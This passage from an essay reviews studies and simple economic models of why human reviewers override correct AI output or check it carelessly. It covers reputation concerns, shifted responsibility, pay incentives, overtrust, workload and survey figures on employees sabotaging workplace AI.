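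The design also made relying on the AI look like changing one's mind, because workers committed to an answer first and the specialist saw how often they abandoned it. They might have been just as reluctant to switch to another person's answer, but Almog had no group that received human advice for comparison. A manager who reads the agent's packet before forming a view has no first answer to give up, so agreeing may be less embarrassing. But the freelancers were competing for one more half-hour job and had no reason to think this AI would replace them. A reviewer with a salary at stake could have a much stronger motive to look independent.

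Almog's model predicts that the same motive will lead workers to follow an AI too often if they think the evaluator rewards reliance, and that this will also reduce their accuracy. Some Glassdoor complaints describe managers who force staff to use AI, and a clerk with such a manager might approve doubtful packets. A firm can't predict whether its reviewers will overrule the AI too often or follow it too often without knowing what they believe their managers want.

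### Whether colleagues think less of people who use AI

Experiments outside Almog's task suggest that workers have good reason to expect a penalty for using AI. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four experiments conducted at Duke University with 4,439 people. In a poster of their earlier results, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), participants expected others to consider them lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI rather than from another source. Other participants did judge employees who used AI this way. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did.

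The penalty for using AI shrank when AI was useful for the task or when the manager used it too, according to Shein (2025) in *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*. Patients may react much as colleagues do. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated fictional family doctors as less warm and less competent if the doctors' advertisements mentioned using AI.

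In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the penalty persists when people can inspect the work. They showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) gives the drop as 13% for women and 6% for men, but Gai told HR Reporter in *'Competence penalty'* that men received no penalty. The two accounts are compatible if the drop for men was small enough to be due to chance. Gai also reported that engineers who expected a larger penalty were less likely to have used the company's AI tool.

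The 9% is a rating of the engineer, although some coverage has presented it as a rating of the code. This matters for oversight because a reviewer might think less of a colleague but still judge the colleague's code fairly. Gai said participants rated the work equally highly for male and female authors, but this doesn't show whether they rated it equally highly with and without AI.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Each piece came with a statement of whether its author had used AI and a title identifying the author as a junior or very senior engineer, both assigned at random. The statement about AI had no detectable effect on ratings of the code's quality, readability or security, on the number of comments reviewers left, or on how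 competent they thought the author was. The estimated effect on competence ratings was −0.03 standard deviations, and the margin of error excluded a penalty as large as the one Gai and her colleagues had found.

Familiarity may explain the different results. Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, while only 41% of engineers at the company in the earlier study had ever used its AI tool. Butler and colleagues point out that the penalty in the earlier study came from engineers who hadn't adopted the tool (−0.46 standard deviations) and was close to zero among those who had (−0.02). If familiarity does reduce the penalty, workers' fear of looking dependent on AI may become outdated as more of their managers use it.

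But some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the sentence about AI. In optional written feedback, only 28 of 238 comments on code with the AI statement mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 comments on code without it. Butler and colleagues didn't ask the engineers directly whether they had noticed the statement. The engineers did rate both the code and its author lower when the author's title was junior, by 0.15 and 0.18 standard deviations.

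All of these experiments concern people who used AI to help them produce something. A reviewer's position differs because her firm has asked her to check an AI's work and presumably hopes that much of it is sound. Colleagues who think an engineer lazy for using AI won't necessarily think the same of an auditor who approves a correct AI draft. Almog's evaluators judged a case closer to the auditor's, and they did penalise agreement with the AI.

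### Why senior people override more

Experienced reviewers might override AI more often because they know more and can spot its mistakes, which improves oversight. They might also override it because they trust it less than it deserves or have a larger reputation to protect, and neither of these reasons improves oversight.

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied the first two among IT support workers at one company. Each worker handled some technical problems by the usual method and others with an algorithmic tool that listed the most likely solutions. Comparing each worker's results with and without the tool removes much of the effect of differences in general ability.

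Allen and Choudhury expected workers to become better at judging the tool's advice as they gained experience, but by less with each additional year. They also expected experienced workers to be more averse to the advice. Together, these effects should make the tool most useful to workers with moderate experience. The results fit this prediction, and only those workers solved significantly more problems with the tool than without it.

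Records of the workers' behaviour show that both the least and the most experienced tended to ignore correct advice. The least experienced seem to have lacked the knowledge to recognise it. The most experienced were the best equipped to judge the advice, but often rejected it anyway. In interviews, they said they were confident in their own understanding of the company's complex systems and felt strongly responsible for anything that might go wrong if they accepted the tool's solution.

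A sense of responsibility is different from a wish to look indispensable. A senior technician who will have to repair the damage from a bad fix has good reason to be cautious, even if nobody is judging her. However, interviews are a poor way to rule out concern for status, since people would rather describe themselves as responsible than as worried about their reputation. Allen and Choudhury note that threats to professional identity were not prominent in this workplace. Their study is therefore good evidence that experts can reject correct advice for other reasons, but it offers little evidence about experts who do feel threatened.

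Experience in a task and seniority in a firm can also have opposite effects. In *Friend or Foe?*, Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2024) studied workers at a large company who assign standard codes to medical charts. An AI tool raised productivity more for coders with more experience in the specific task, but less for senior coders. The researchers attribute the smaller gain not to seniority itself but to senior coders' lower trust in the AI, which probably came from their broader responsibilities. This agrees with what the IT workers described in interviews. But slow checking could also reduce the gain, as could needless overrides, so the study can't establish how often senior coders rejected correct answers.

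Some of the extra caution may be useful. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of software developers, those with more years of experience reported reading AI-written code more carefully (correlation 0.27) and were less likely to accept an answer because the AI presented it confidently (−0.26). Developers who read more carefully also reported fewer cases of accepting code that later turned out to have a bug. These correlations are modest and based on self-reports, but they fit the idea that experience improves checking.

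The evidence that senior people override more to protect their standing is weaker. In Almog's experiment, making AI reliance visible had similar effects on freelancers with long and short Upwork histories, whether he measured history by earnings or by completed jobs. If people with more established reputations were more anxious to protect them, the effect should have been larger for experienced freelancers. But freelancers have no rank in a firm, and the specialist saw only anonymous profiles, so a long history gave them little standing to defend.

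Senior staff may not have the stronger motive to override correct AI answers. In Weitzner's model, a worker overrides because his manager is unsure how skilled he is. A controller who has worked at a firm for twenty years has already shown how good she is at finding bad budgets, so she has less need to prove it. An AI agent could make her manager unsure again, since he may know that she is better than her colleagues without knowing whether she is better than the agent. A new employee has more to prove, though a smaller reputation to lose.

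None of these studies separates the effects of knowledge, distrust and concern for standing on senior reviewers' overrides, but combining their designs could. Senior and junior reviewers at one firm would check the same set of AI answers, some with planted errors. Their manager would see everyone's accuracy, but would see their override rates for only a random half of the cases. The three explanations predict different results for the senior reviewers.

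| Explanation | Planted errors caught, compared with juniors | Correct answers overridden when the manager can't see overrides | Effect of letting the manager see overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know more | More | No more than juniors | No larger than for juniors |
| They trust AI less | More | More than juniors | No larger than for juniors |
| They have more standing to lose | About the same | No more than juniors | A larger rise in overrides of correct answers |

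More than one explanation could be true, in which case the results would be a mixture of these patterns. The experimenter would also need to separate distrust from a sense of responsibility, perhaps by promising half of the reviewers that they won't have to answer for an AI error they miss or repair the damage. If senior reviewers given this promise stopped overriding correct answers, responsibility would be the more likely cause. If they kept overriding them even when nobody could see it, they probably trusted the AI too little.

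## Why reviewers check AI work carelessly

Reviewers can also let AI errors through by checking carelessly. Resentment might cause this, since an angry reviewer may see little reason to protect the firm from its new software's mistakes. But reviewers with no grievance also check carelessly if they don't feel responsible for the work, gain little from finding rare errors, trust the AI too much or have too much to read.

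### An AI tool, an AI employee and a human employee

Wiles and colleagues also ran an experiment with the managers who had described their firms' organisational charts. About a week after the survey, 857 of the 1,261 managers returned for a second session, and the researchers analysed the results of the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers checked budgets, and human-resources managers checked job descriptions.

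The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of how the documents were drafted. One group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool that was new to them. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisational chart. The third group read the same about Alex, a human employee. The AI tool and the AI employee therefore differed in more than job title. A manager might check ALEX-3's drafts less closely because it had six months' experience, or because she hadn't produced them herself.

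Across all the managers, the label made almost no difference to review quality. The average F1 was 0.48 under the AI tool label, and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about four points under the AI employee label. Managers missed most of the planted errors whatever the label.

The results were different for managers who had said that their own firm lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

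| Measure | AI tool label, all managers | Change under AI employee label | AI tool label, firms with AI on the chart | Change under AI employee label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.004 | 0.37 | −0.071 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.026 | 0.70 | −0.077 |
| Managers who requested costly extra review | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
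| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

In the abstract on her research page, *Works in Progress*, Wiles reports that the main changes for these managers were a 16% drop in error catching and a 44% rise in requests for additional review.

Almost every manager asked for a second review when there was no penalty for doing so, so the researchers offered the choice again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for a second review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if they had caught more than half. When the work was labeled as an AI employee's, managers caught about 30% of the errors on average, so asking was often the right choice. In firms with AI on the organization chart, that label increased the share of managers whose choice matched their own results by about 17 percentage points.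 Some of these managers may have known that they had checked badly, in which case asking for help was sensible, though it left the checking to a colleague.

The evidence for this subgroup is fairly thin. If it made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it contained about 190 managers, or roughly 60 per label. The contrast with other firms was statistically significant for F1 (p ≈ 0.03), stronger for costly escalation, and weaker for managers' own responsibility (p ≈ 0.06). The researchers also didn't choose at random which firms put AI on their charts, and those that did were larger on average, with managers who were less senior. Wiles and colleagues looked for the same pattern among daily AI users, technology firms and large firms, and did not find it.

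Bedard (2026) publicly registered the experiment reported in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* before the second session, but the analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers had planned to compare firms with and without AI on their charts. The detailed figures come from a preliminary March 2026 draft. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version with a slightly different title, and the figures in that version may differ.

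### Shifted responsibility

Press accounts have made the result look broader and more closely connected with fear than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in some firms. The 18% is close to the roughly 19% fall in recall in that subgroup (7.1 points from 37%). The 16% in the abstract refers to F1.

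*Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that managers assigned an AI employee were 7% more concerned about being replaced and trusted their firm's plans for AI 10% less. The draft paper shows no such effect on job worries. About 21% of managers agreed that they were worried about their job security when the AI was labeled a tool, and labeling it an employee changed this by less than one percentage point.

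The press figures may come from the earlier survey, in which managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more worried about their jobs and had less trust in how their firm would use AI. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) links how leaders framed AI to a similar figure, a 13% greater likelihood of uncertainty about professional identity. These are correlations, and leaders who talk about AI colleagues may also be planning to cut jobs.

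Responsibility explains the experiment's results better than resentment does. Recall and precision both fell, which fits careless review better than the harsher review that anger at ALEX-3 might have produced. The share of responsibility managers assigned to leaders fell by about three points, a change that could be due to chance. That share might have risen if managers had let bad drafts through out of anger at their employer and blamed the leadership. Across all firms, the AI employee label also made managers 11 percentage points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, which resentment would be unlikely to cause.

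Greater trust in ALEX-3 is not a good explanation either. The label did not make managers significantly more confident about signing off the documents, and in the subgroup it made them more likely to want a second review. Wiles told HCAMag that managers didn't necessarily think the AI's work was good but felt that "it's already not my job". She argued that someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet blames herself, but might blame the spreadsheet if everyone called it Steve. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass says a manager whose firm has an agent named Kevin described people there asking "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

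Managers who read about Alex, the human employee, assigned about 12 points more responsibility to their team than those who read about the AI tool, but most of this was responsibility that the second group had assigned to the AI. The share managers assigned to themselves was only about three points lower when they read about Alex. Krass reports that managers checked most carefully when they thought a person had done the work, but they reviewed the documents equally well under both labels, with an average F1 of 0.48.

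The responsibility explanation could have cause and effect reversed. Managers divided the responsibility after they had reviewed the documents, so those who knew they had done a poor job may have shifted the blame. To test the direction of the effect, researchers would have to vary who is responsible before the review begins, for example by naming an accountable person.

The experiment also doesn't show that threat has no effect on careful checking. In firms with AI on the org chart, the AI employee label raised the share of managers worried about their jobs by an estimated four percentage points. That could be chance, but the group was small enough that the researchers could have missed a larger rise. ALEX-3 was also fictional, so it could not take anyone's job, and about two-thirds of the managers were directors or more senior. One manager told the researchers that putting AI on the chart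 was a good way to make people feel "easily replaced by AI". A clerk who sees a real agent appear beside him on the chart might feel this much more strongly than a finance director reading about ALEX-3.

A reviewer who feels less responsible may still be blamed. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that when an employee works with AI on morally sensitive decisions, such as lending and hiring, others can come to treat the employee as the main person responsible. A manager might check a draft less because it seems to be ALEX-3's work, while her colleagues hold her more responsible because ALEX-3 is only software.

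### Rare errors and the reward for finding them

A reviewer may also have a financial reason not to check. Suppose a firm pays her a bonus B for each item that is correct after her review, and the AI gets a share p of items wrong. Careful checking raises her chance of catching an error by Δq and costs her c in time and effort. It changes her pay only when the AI is wrong and she catches the mistake, so checking is worth her while only if:

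B ≥ c / (p × Δq)

Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for each item without a missed error, and checking costs her $0.30 per item in effort but raises her chance of catching an error by 0.6. If the AI makes errors in 10% of items, the bonus must be at least $5 to make checking worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 1%, the bonus must be at least $50, and a reviewer who approves everything unread earns an average of $49.50 per item. If she catches nothing without effort, checking carefully raises her average to $49.80. The extra $0.30 only just covers her effort, although the firm is paying almost $50 per item.

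Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this problem, which Bastani and Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that it arises under any payment that depends only on whether the final outputs are correct and never falls as more of them are correct. This includes bonuses per item, bonuses for overall accuracy, and payments based on random spot checks. Spot checks don't solve the problem because the AI is usually right on those items too, so a reviewer who does nothing still passes most of the checks.

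How quickly the minimum expected payment rises as errors become rarer depends on the scheme. If payments rise linearly with the number of correct items, the minimum is proportional to 1/p, so it rises tenfold when the error rate p falls from 10% to 1%. For the wider class of schemes, Yin and colleagues prove a lower minimum that grows with the logarithm of 1/p. For a reviewer who values every extra dollar equally, that minimum only doubles over the same range. A better scheme might therefore cost much less than $50 per item, but its cost would still grow without limit as errors became rarer.

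Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching errors that the firm has planted. The firm replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one in a random share ρ of items, which they call sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus b each time the reviewer corrects one. The reviewer doesn't know which items these are, so she has to check them all. Checking is worthwhile if ρ × Δq × b ≥ c, whatever the AI's error rate. With errors planted in 5% of items and the same figures as before, a bonus of $10 is enough. The average bonus paid is 5% × 0.6 × $10, or $0.30 per item, plus the cost of preparing the planted errors.

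A firm could create these items by altering the AI's answers or by reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered answers are easier to produce in large numbers, but reviewers may learn to recognise them if they don't look like the AI's usual mistakes. Real mistakes avoid this problem, though a firm with a very accurate AI may not have many.

The theorem assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate and choose the level of effort that benefits them most. Yin and colleagues applied their method to existing data from an election survey and a study of proteins, using assumed formulas for how reviewers respond to pay. The method cut the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by about 80% and 70%, respectively. These simulations are evidence that the payment scheme works if reviewers behave as the model assumes, but they don't show that people behave this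 way. Many reviewers also receive a salary and check partly out of conscience or fear of dismissal, which can motivate them without a $50 bonus.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* presents another model, in which small differences in people's ability to verify AI work can lead to sharply different behaviour. Some workers use AI well, while others rationally delegate too much and check too little. If this is right, two clerks could have the same pay and the same feelings about the agent, yet one might check every packet and the other almost none because they differ in verification skill. To an observer, this would look like a difference in attitude.

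The documents and rewards were the same under every label in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, so pay can't easily explain why the AI employee label mattered. But managers could have expected different pay under different labels if they thought an established AI employee would make fewer mistakes than a tool they had just started using.

### Trusting the AI too much

Better AI can make people check its work less. In an experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its recommendations more often, and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI.

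Overtrust could explain this, if the recruiters believed the better AI was more reliable than it was. Dell'Acqua's explanation is closer to the incentive problem, in that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is usually right. Neither explanation requires the recruiters to resent the AI. The two explanations suggest different tests. If recruiters overestimate the AI, showing them its true error rate should make them check more. If they already know the error rate and don't think checking is worth the effort, showing it to them won't change much, but a bonus for each error caught should.

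An experiment on teachers by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos shows that people can distrust AI and still defer to it. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, describes how more than 1,300 teachers in Greece each reviewed a piece of student work marked five out of ten. The mark was always wrong, as some teachers saw work that deserved eight and others saw work that deserved two. The researchers told some teachers that an AI had given the mark and others that a human colleague had. They gave the teachers a checklist of which parts of the answer were right and wrong.

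When the mark they were checking was too harsh, the teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct one under the AI label, but when it was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for this difference, because teachers who didn't bother to check the AI's work should have left both kinds of error uncorrected, and the checklist made the right mark fairly easy to work out.

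The teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign of competence. In the harsh condition, higher ratings of the AI's ability and responsibility statistically accounted for more than half of the label's effect. In the generous condition, teachers rated the AI poorly on ability, fairness and other qualities, and corrected its marks. These ratings don't prove what caused the teachers' decisions, since a teacher may accept a mark first and then rate the grader as competent.

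The teachers generally considered AI less fair, less competent and less accountable than a human colleague, and most didn't want to use it for grading. Megalokonomou told Dolan that this distrust did not make them more vigilant. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, whom a school might well choose to oversee its AI. A firm therefore can't assume that reviewers who criticize an AI will check its work strictly, or that those comfortable with technology will spot its mistakes.

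Teachers can distrust AI without resenting it, though. The researchers did not take anything away from the teachers or suggest that AI would replace them. Many objected to AI grading because software can't take account of a student's circumstances, such as a learning difficulty, and a teacher can hold this view without being angry or afraid for her job. The experiment also covered only one piece of work per teacher, so it can't show whether teachers would have become more suspicious after seeing the AI give many harsh marks.

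### More work than reviewers can read

A reviewer who wants to check everything may not have time. AI can produce drafts much faster than people can read them, and firms often increase output without adding reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that had ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone normally reviews before accepting. By the company's own measure, accepted pull requests per engineer rose 2.31 times.

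*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a company with the same kind of order, apparently this one, where the amount of code to review grew as fast as output and AI largely replaced human reviewers. It also reports interviews with 24 developers who had a lot of code to review, and describes how a growing volume of code can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. These developers also used AI to help with reviews, for example to explain a change or decide which parts deserved most attention, and said that it improved quality and speed.

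He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid. This is some evidence that the extra code wasn't noticeably worse, even with less human review. But developers undo a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. A minor security flaw could stay in the program for years without affecting this figure.

Human review has become uneven on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 collections of AI-related code there from 224 organisations. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) with no trace of AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024, before AI coding agents were in use. The share was typically lower for pull requests with traces of AI, by a median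 of 8.1 percentage points.

That gap disappears when the researchers weight the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of people who submit many AI-written changes account for much of it. It therefore may not mean that people generally neglect AI-written code. Among "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell below 30%. The same kind of contributor already had only about 50% of their changes reviewed in early 2024, so AI can't explain all of the difference. A missing review also isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, since a team may have decided that certain changes don't need one.

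The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues may also have been short of time. They had twenty minutes for five documents, or four minutes each, which could partly explain why they missed so many errors. But every group had the same limit, so time pressure alone can't explain why the AI employee label made a difference in some firms.

In an ordinary workplace, reviewers' workload is hard to separate from their resentment as a cause of careless checking, because the same decision can increase both. A firm that orders its staff to double their output with AI gives reviewers more to read, and may also make them angry or afraid for their jobs. If reviewers then miss more errors and a survey finds that they are also more resentful, the resentment may not be the cause, because the most resentful reviewers may also have the most work.

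### What would show that resentment lowers effort

To isolate resentment, an experimenter would have to give some reviewers a grievance without changing their workload, their future pay or the AI's error rate. For example, reviewers could complete a first round of work for a promised bonus. One group would receive it in full. Another would lose half through a lottery they had known about from the start. The third would lose the same amount because a manager decided, after they had met their targets, to spend the money on the AI. All three groups would then check the same AI drafts, which would contain planted errors, with the same time limit and pay for each correct decision.

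Comparing the groups that lost money would separate the effect of unfairness from the effect of the loss. The experimenter would need to measure anger to confirm that the manager's decision had caused resentment. Reviewers would also need to report how many errors they expected and how responsible they felt for the result. If reviewers with a grievance spent less time reading and had a lower d', but matched the lottery group in expectations and sense of responsibility, resentment would be the most likely cause.

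Reading time matters because an angry reviewer might notice an error and deliberately approve the draft anyway, which would lower her H just as not reading it would. At the end, the experimenter could offer every reviewer a separate payment for naming errors they had noticed, including those in drafts they had approved. A reviewer who could name errors in drafts she had approved had paid attention, so paying her more to read carefully wouldn't address her reason for approving them.

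No published study seems to have made this comparison. Wiles and colleagues varied the AI's role but not whether managers had lost anything because of it, and Goulas and colleagues measured teachers' distrust without giving them a grievance. Abraham, Botelho and Carter studied people who had been unfairly passed over, but measured how generously they judged their peers, not how carefully they read. Yam and colleagues linked insecurity to burnout but did not test how carefully people checked work.

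## Reviewers who may lose their jobs to the AI they check

A reviewer who honestly approves the invoice agent's work can help put herself out of a job, because the firm may decide that nobody needs to check the agent if its trial ends with a low rejection rate. No published experiment seems to have threatened a random half of reviewers with replacement or lost status and then measured how well all of them judged an AI's work. The available evidence comes from experiments on related questions, surveys in which workers admit to undermining AI, and a few accounts of people training their replacements.

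### Experiments that come close

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, randomly assigned 1,039 employed Americans to watch one of two videos. Both showed AI communicating with customers, doing administrative work and drafting presentations, but only one explained that employers can train such systems on records from monitoring staff. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from learning that their own work could help to build the AI. A reviewer whose corrections improve the agent is in a similar position.

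Workers who saw the explanation were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or withhold documentation of their work. They gave up no money by saying so, but a later version of the study, with 971 participants, offered a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey answers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of those who saw the explanation turned down the bonus, compared with 25% of the other group.

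Workers may have refused for reasons other than fear of replacement. Some may have wanted more than $10 because they had just learned that their data were valuable, and others may have been thinking of their privacy. The study also measured what workers kept to themselves, not how they judged an AI's output. A clerk who withheld her expertise in the same way might reject every bad draft without explaining what was wrong with it, which would protect the firm from errors but teach the AI very little.

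Other experiments have varied threat but did not measure how fairly people judge an AI's work. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), participants imagined getting help from a colleague or from ChatGPT, either on request or unasked. They rated how much the helper made them question their competence and whether they would accept its help. A person can turn down an AI's help and still judge its work fairly. *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* describes a field survey by Liang and Xue in which physicians resisted diagnostic AI because they were worried about losing face. The survey did not assign that worry at random, and physicians who resist a system may still judge its diagnoses correctly.

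The freelancers Almog hired competed only with each other for more work, but a small change to his design would provide the missing test. He could ask freelancers to check the AI's answers and tell a random half that the client will use their reports to decide whether to keep hiring people for this work.

Even in such a test, a harsh report might be sincere. In *Creative destruction* (2026), people designed games that competed with AI-made games in an experimental market. The AI's games outperformed those of both amateurs and professionals, even when buyers knew no human was involved. The human designers had expected to outsell the AI and changed their minds only after seeing it at work. A controller who has never used the agent may also honestly underrate it, though that is less plausible once she has checked its budgets for a year.

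### When a false rejection pays

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, can show when a purely self-interested reviewer would reject a draft that she knows is sound. Let W be the value of the job to her and Δ the fall in her risk of replacement from one false rejection. The reward she gives up by judging the draft wrongly is b, the share of decisions that the firm audits is a, and the penalty if an audit exposes her is F. (This F has nothing to do with the share of sound items flagged in the earlier formulas.) Misreporting pays when:

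ΔW > b + aF

Suppose the job is worth $60,000 to her and one false rejection lowers her risk of replacement by a tenth of a percentage point. The lie is then worth $60 to her. With a $5 reward for accuracy and a $200 penalty, lying costs her $25 on average if the firm audits 10% of decisions and $65 if it audits 30%. She gains from lying whenever the audit rate is below 27.5%.

W is what she would lose by being out of this job, not her salary. If she could soon find similar work and would lose only $20,000, the lie would be worth $20 and wouldn't pay even at the 10% audit rate. A specialist whose skills no other employer wants has much more to lose. The model also assumes that an audit always exposes a false rejection. An auditor can easily show that an order number was correct, but not that a memo was clear enough. If audits expose only half of the false rejections, a 30% audit rate has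 the same deterrent effect as a 15% rate with perfect audits, and the lie pays again ($60 against $35).

The least certain quantity is Δ, which depends on how many other people are reviewing the agent. Suppose ten clerks check 1,000 drafts each, and the firm will replace all ten unless they reject at least 500 of the 10,000 drafts. One clerk's false rejection saves their jobs only if the other rejections total exactly 499. If that total is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, the chance is 1 in 1,000, which gives the Δ of 0.001 used above. With 100 clerks, 100,000 drafts and a threshold of 5,000, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. The false rejection is then worth only $6 to the clerk, against a cost of $25.

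But the lie also protects her colleagues' jobs. It is worth $600 to the clerks as a group whether ten of them gain $60 each or a hundred gain $6 each. A large pool therefore makes lying unprofitable for a clerk who thinks only of herself, but not for clerks who are loyal to each other or have agreed to be strict. Colleagues might also press honest clerks to reject more.

Cullen and colleagues make a related assumption in their model, where one worker's knowledge can substitute for another's in training an AI. If the firm already has records from many workers, one more worker's silence does little to limit the AI. This makes the refusals in their experiment harder to explain by self-interest alone. One person's old survey answers could hardly affect whether AI replaces survey-takers, yet the explanation led an extra 16% of participants to give up $10. They may have overestimated their influence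 or objected on principle to helping. If reviewers behave similarly, some will misreport even when Δ is close to zero.

### Rejecting sound work or letting errors through

A reviewer who wants to make the agent look bad can do it honestly, by looking for its real errors and reporting every one. The threat to her job then makes her better at catching flawed drafts. If she turns to sabotage instead, she can reject sound drafts or let errors through, and her choice should depend on whom she expects the firm to blame.

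If the reviewer lets an error through, it at first counts as another approval, which helps the agent. The error harms the agent only if someone discovers it before the firm decides about her job, and the discovery may harm her too, because she approved the draft.

In the same example, suppose that an error she approves has a 20% chance of coming to light in time, and that its discovery would lower her risk of replacement by 0.01, ten times as much as a rejection does. Letting the error through is then worth $120 to her before any blame. Catching it is worth $65, with $60 from one more rejection and $5 from the reward. Leaving audits aside, suppose also that she loses $2,000 whenever the firm blames her for an error that comes to light. If it blames her half the time, her expected loss is $200, and she does better to catch the error. If it blames her one time in ten, her expected loss is only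 $40, and letting the error through is worth $80, more than catching it.

A reviewer who expects to be blamed for missed errors would therefore be more likely to sabotage the agent by rejecting sound drafts, and her records would suggest that she is harsh but misses very little. A reviewer who expects the firm to blame the agent or its supplier might let serious errors through, and her records would look like a careless reviewer's. Letting an error through would be safer for her at firms where managers readily hold the AI responsible, as managers with AI agents on their organisational charts did in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues.

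### What counts as sabotage

Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, commissioned the most widely quoted survey of workers who undermine AI. With the research firm Workplace Intelligence, it surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives between December 2025 and January 2026. Among the employees, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and the share rose to 44% among Gen Z employees.

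Most of the acts behind this figure don't involve judging AI work unfairly. Writer's own examples are entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of AI training and ignoring the company's AI guidelines. The acts closest to a dishonest review are in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026), which reports that some employees tampered with performance reviews or deliberately produced poor work to make AI look less effective.

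The published summaries of the 2026 survey don't give a separate percentage for these acts. The 2025 survey, in which 31% admitted sabotage, is a better guide. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions Tension and Sabotage* (2025) gives figures for several acts.

| Act, 2025 survey | Share of employees | Could it make AI look worse than it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | No |
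| Using AI tools that the employer doesn't permit | 20% | No |
| Knowing of an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% | No, it hides a failure |
| Tampering with performance metrics, producing poor work on purpose, refusing AI tools or outputs, or refusing AI training | About 10% | Yes, at least the first two |

It's unclear whether the 10% applies to each act in the last row or to all of them together. EMARKETER's *GenAI adoption faces employee sabotage, power struggles between departments* reports that one worker in ten tampered with metrics. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* applies the figure to the acts as a group, in which case fewer than one in ten tampered with metrics, and perhaps far fewer. So probably no more than about 10% of workers falsified evidence about AI's performance, compared with a headline figure of 31%. Those workers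 weren't necessarily reviewers. Someone in sales could make an AI tool look useless by misreporting how much time it saved, without approving or rejecting its work.

The 2026 headline figure of 29% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of that survey. According to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. If that counts as sabotage, at least 35% were saboteurs. The 29% may come from a question that asked people whether they saw themselves as sabotaging the strategy, and some who pasted a contract into a chatbot presumably thought they were just doing their work.

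TechCentral, a South African technology news site, makes a similar objection. It points out that employees often use unapproved tools because the approved ones are slower or less capable, and that Writer has a commercial interest in research that urges executives to move faster on AI. Writer's own article on the results also promotes its product, claiming an average return of 333%. In Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, Writer praises the research firm for its work over several "campaigns" together. A vendor has little reason to define sabotage narrowly when a broad definition makes a better headline, though none of this means that anyone invented the numbers.

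Fear of losing their job was the saboteurs' most common reason, but only 30% of them gave it, or about 9% of all the employees surveyed. Other reasons were concerns about security (28%), a feeling that AI reduced their value or creativity (26%), and a badly executed strategy (26%). Feeling less valuable or creative is close to status threat, while the complaints about security and strategy could be reasonable criticisms of the company.

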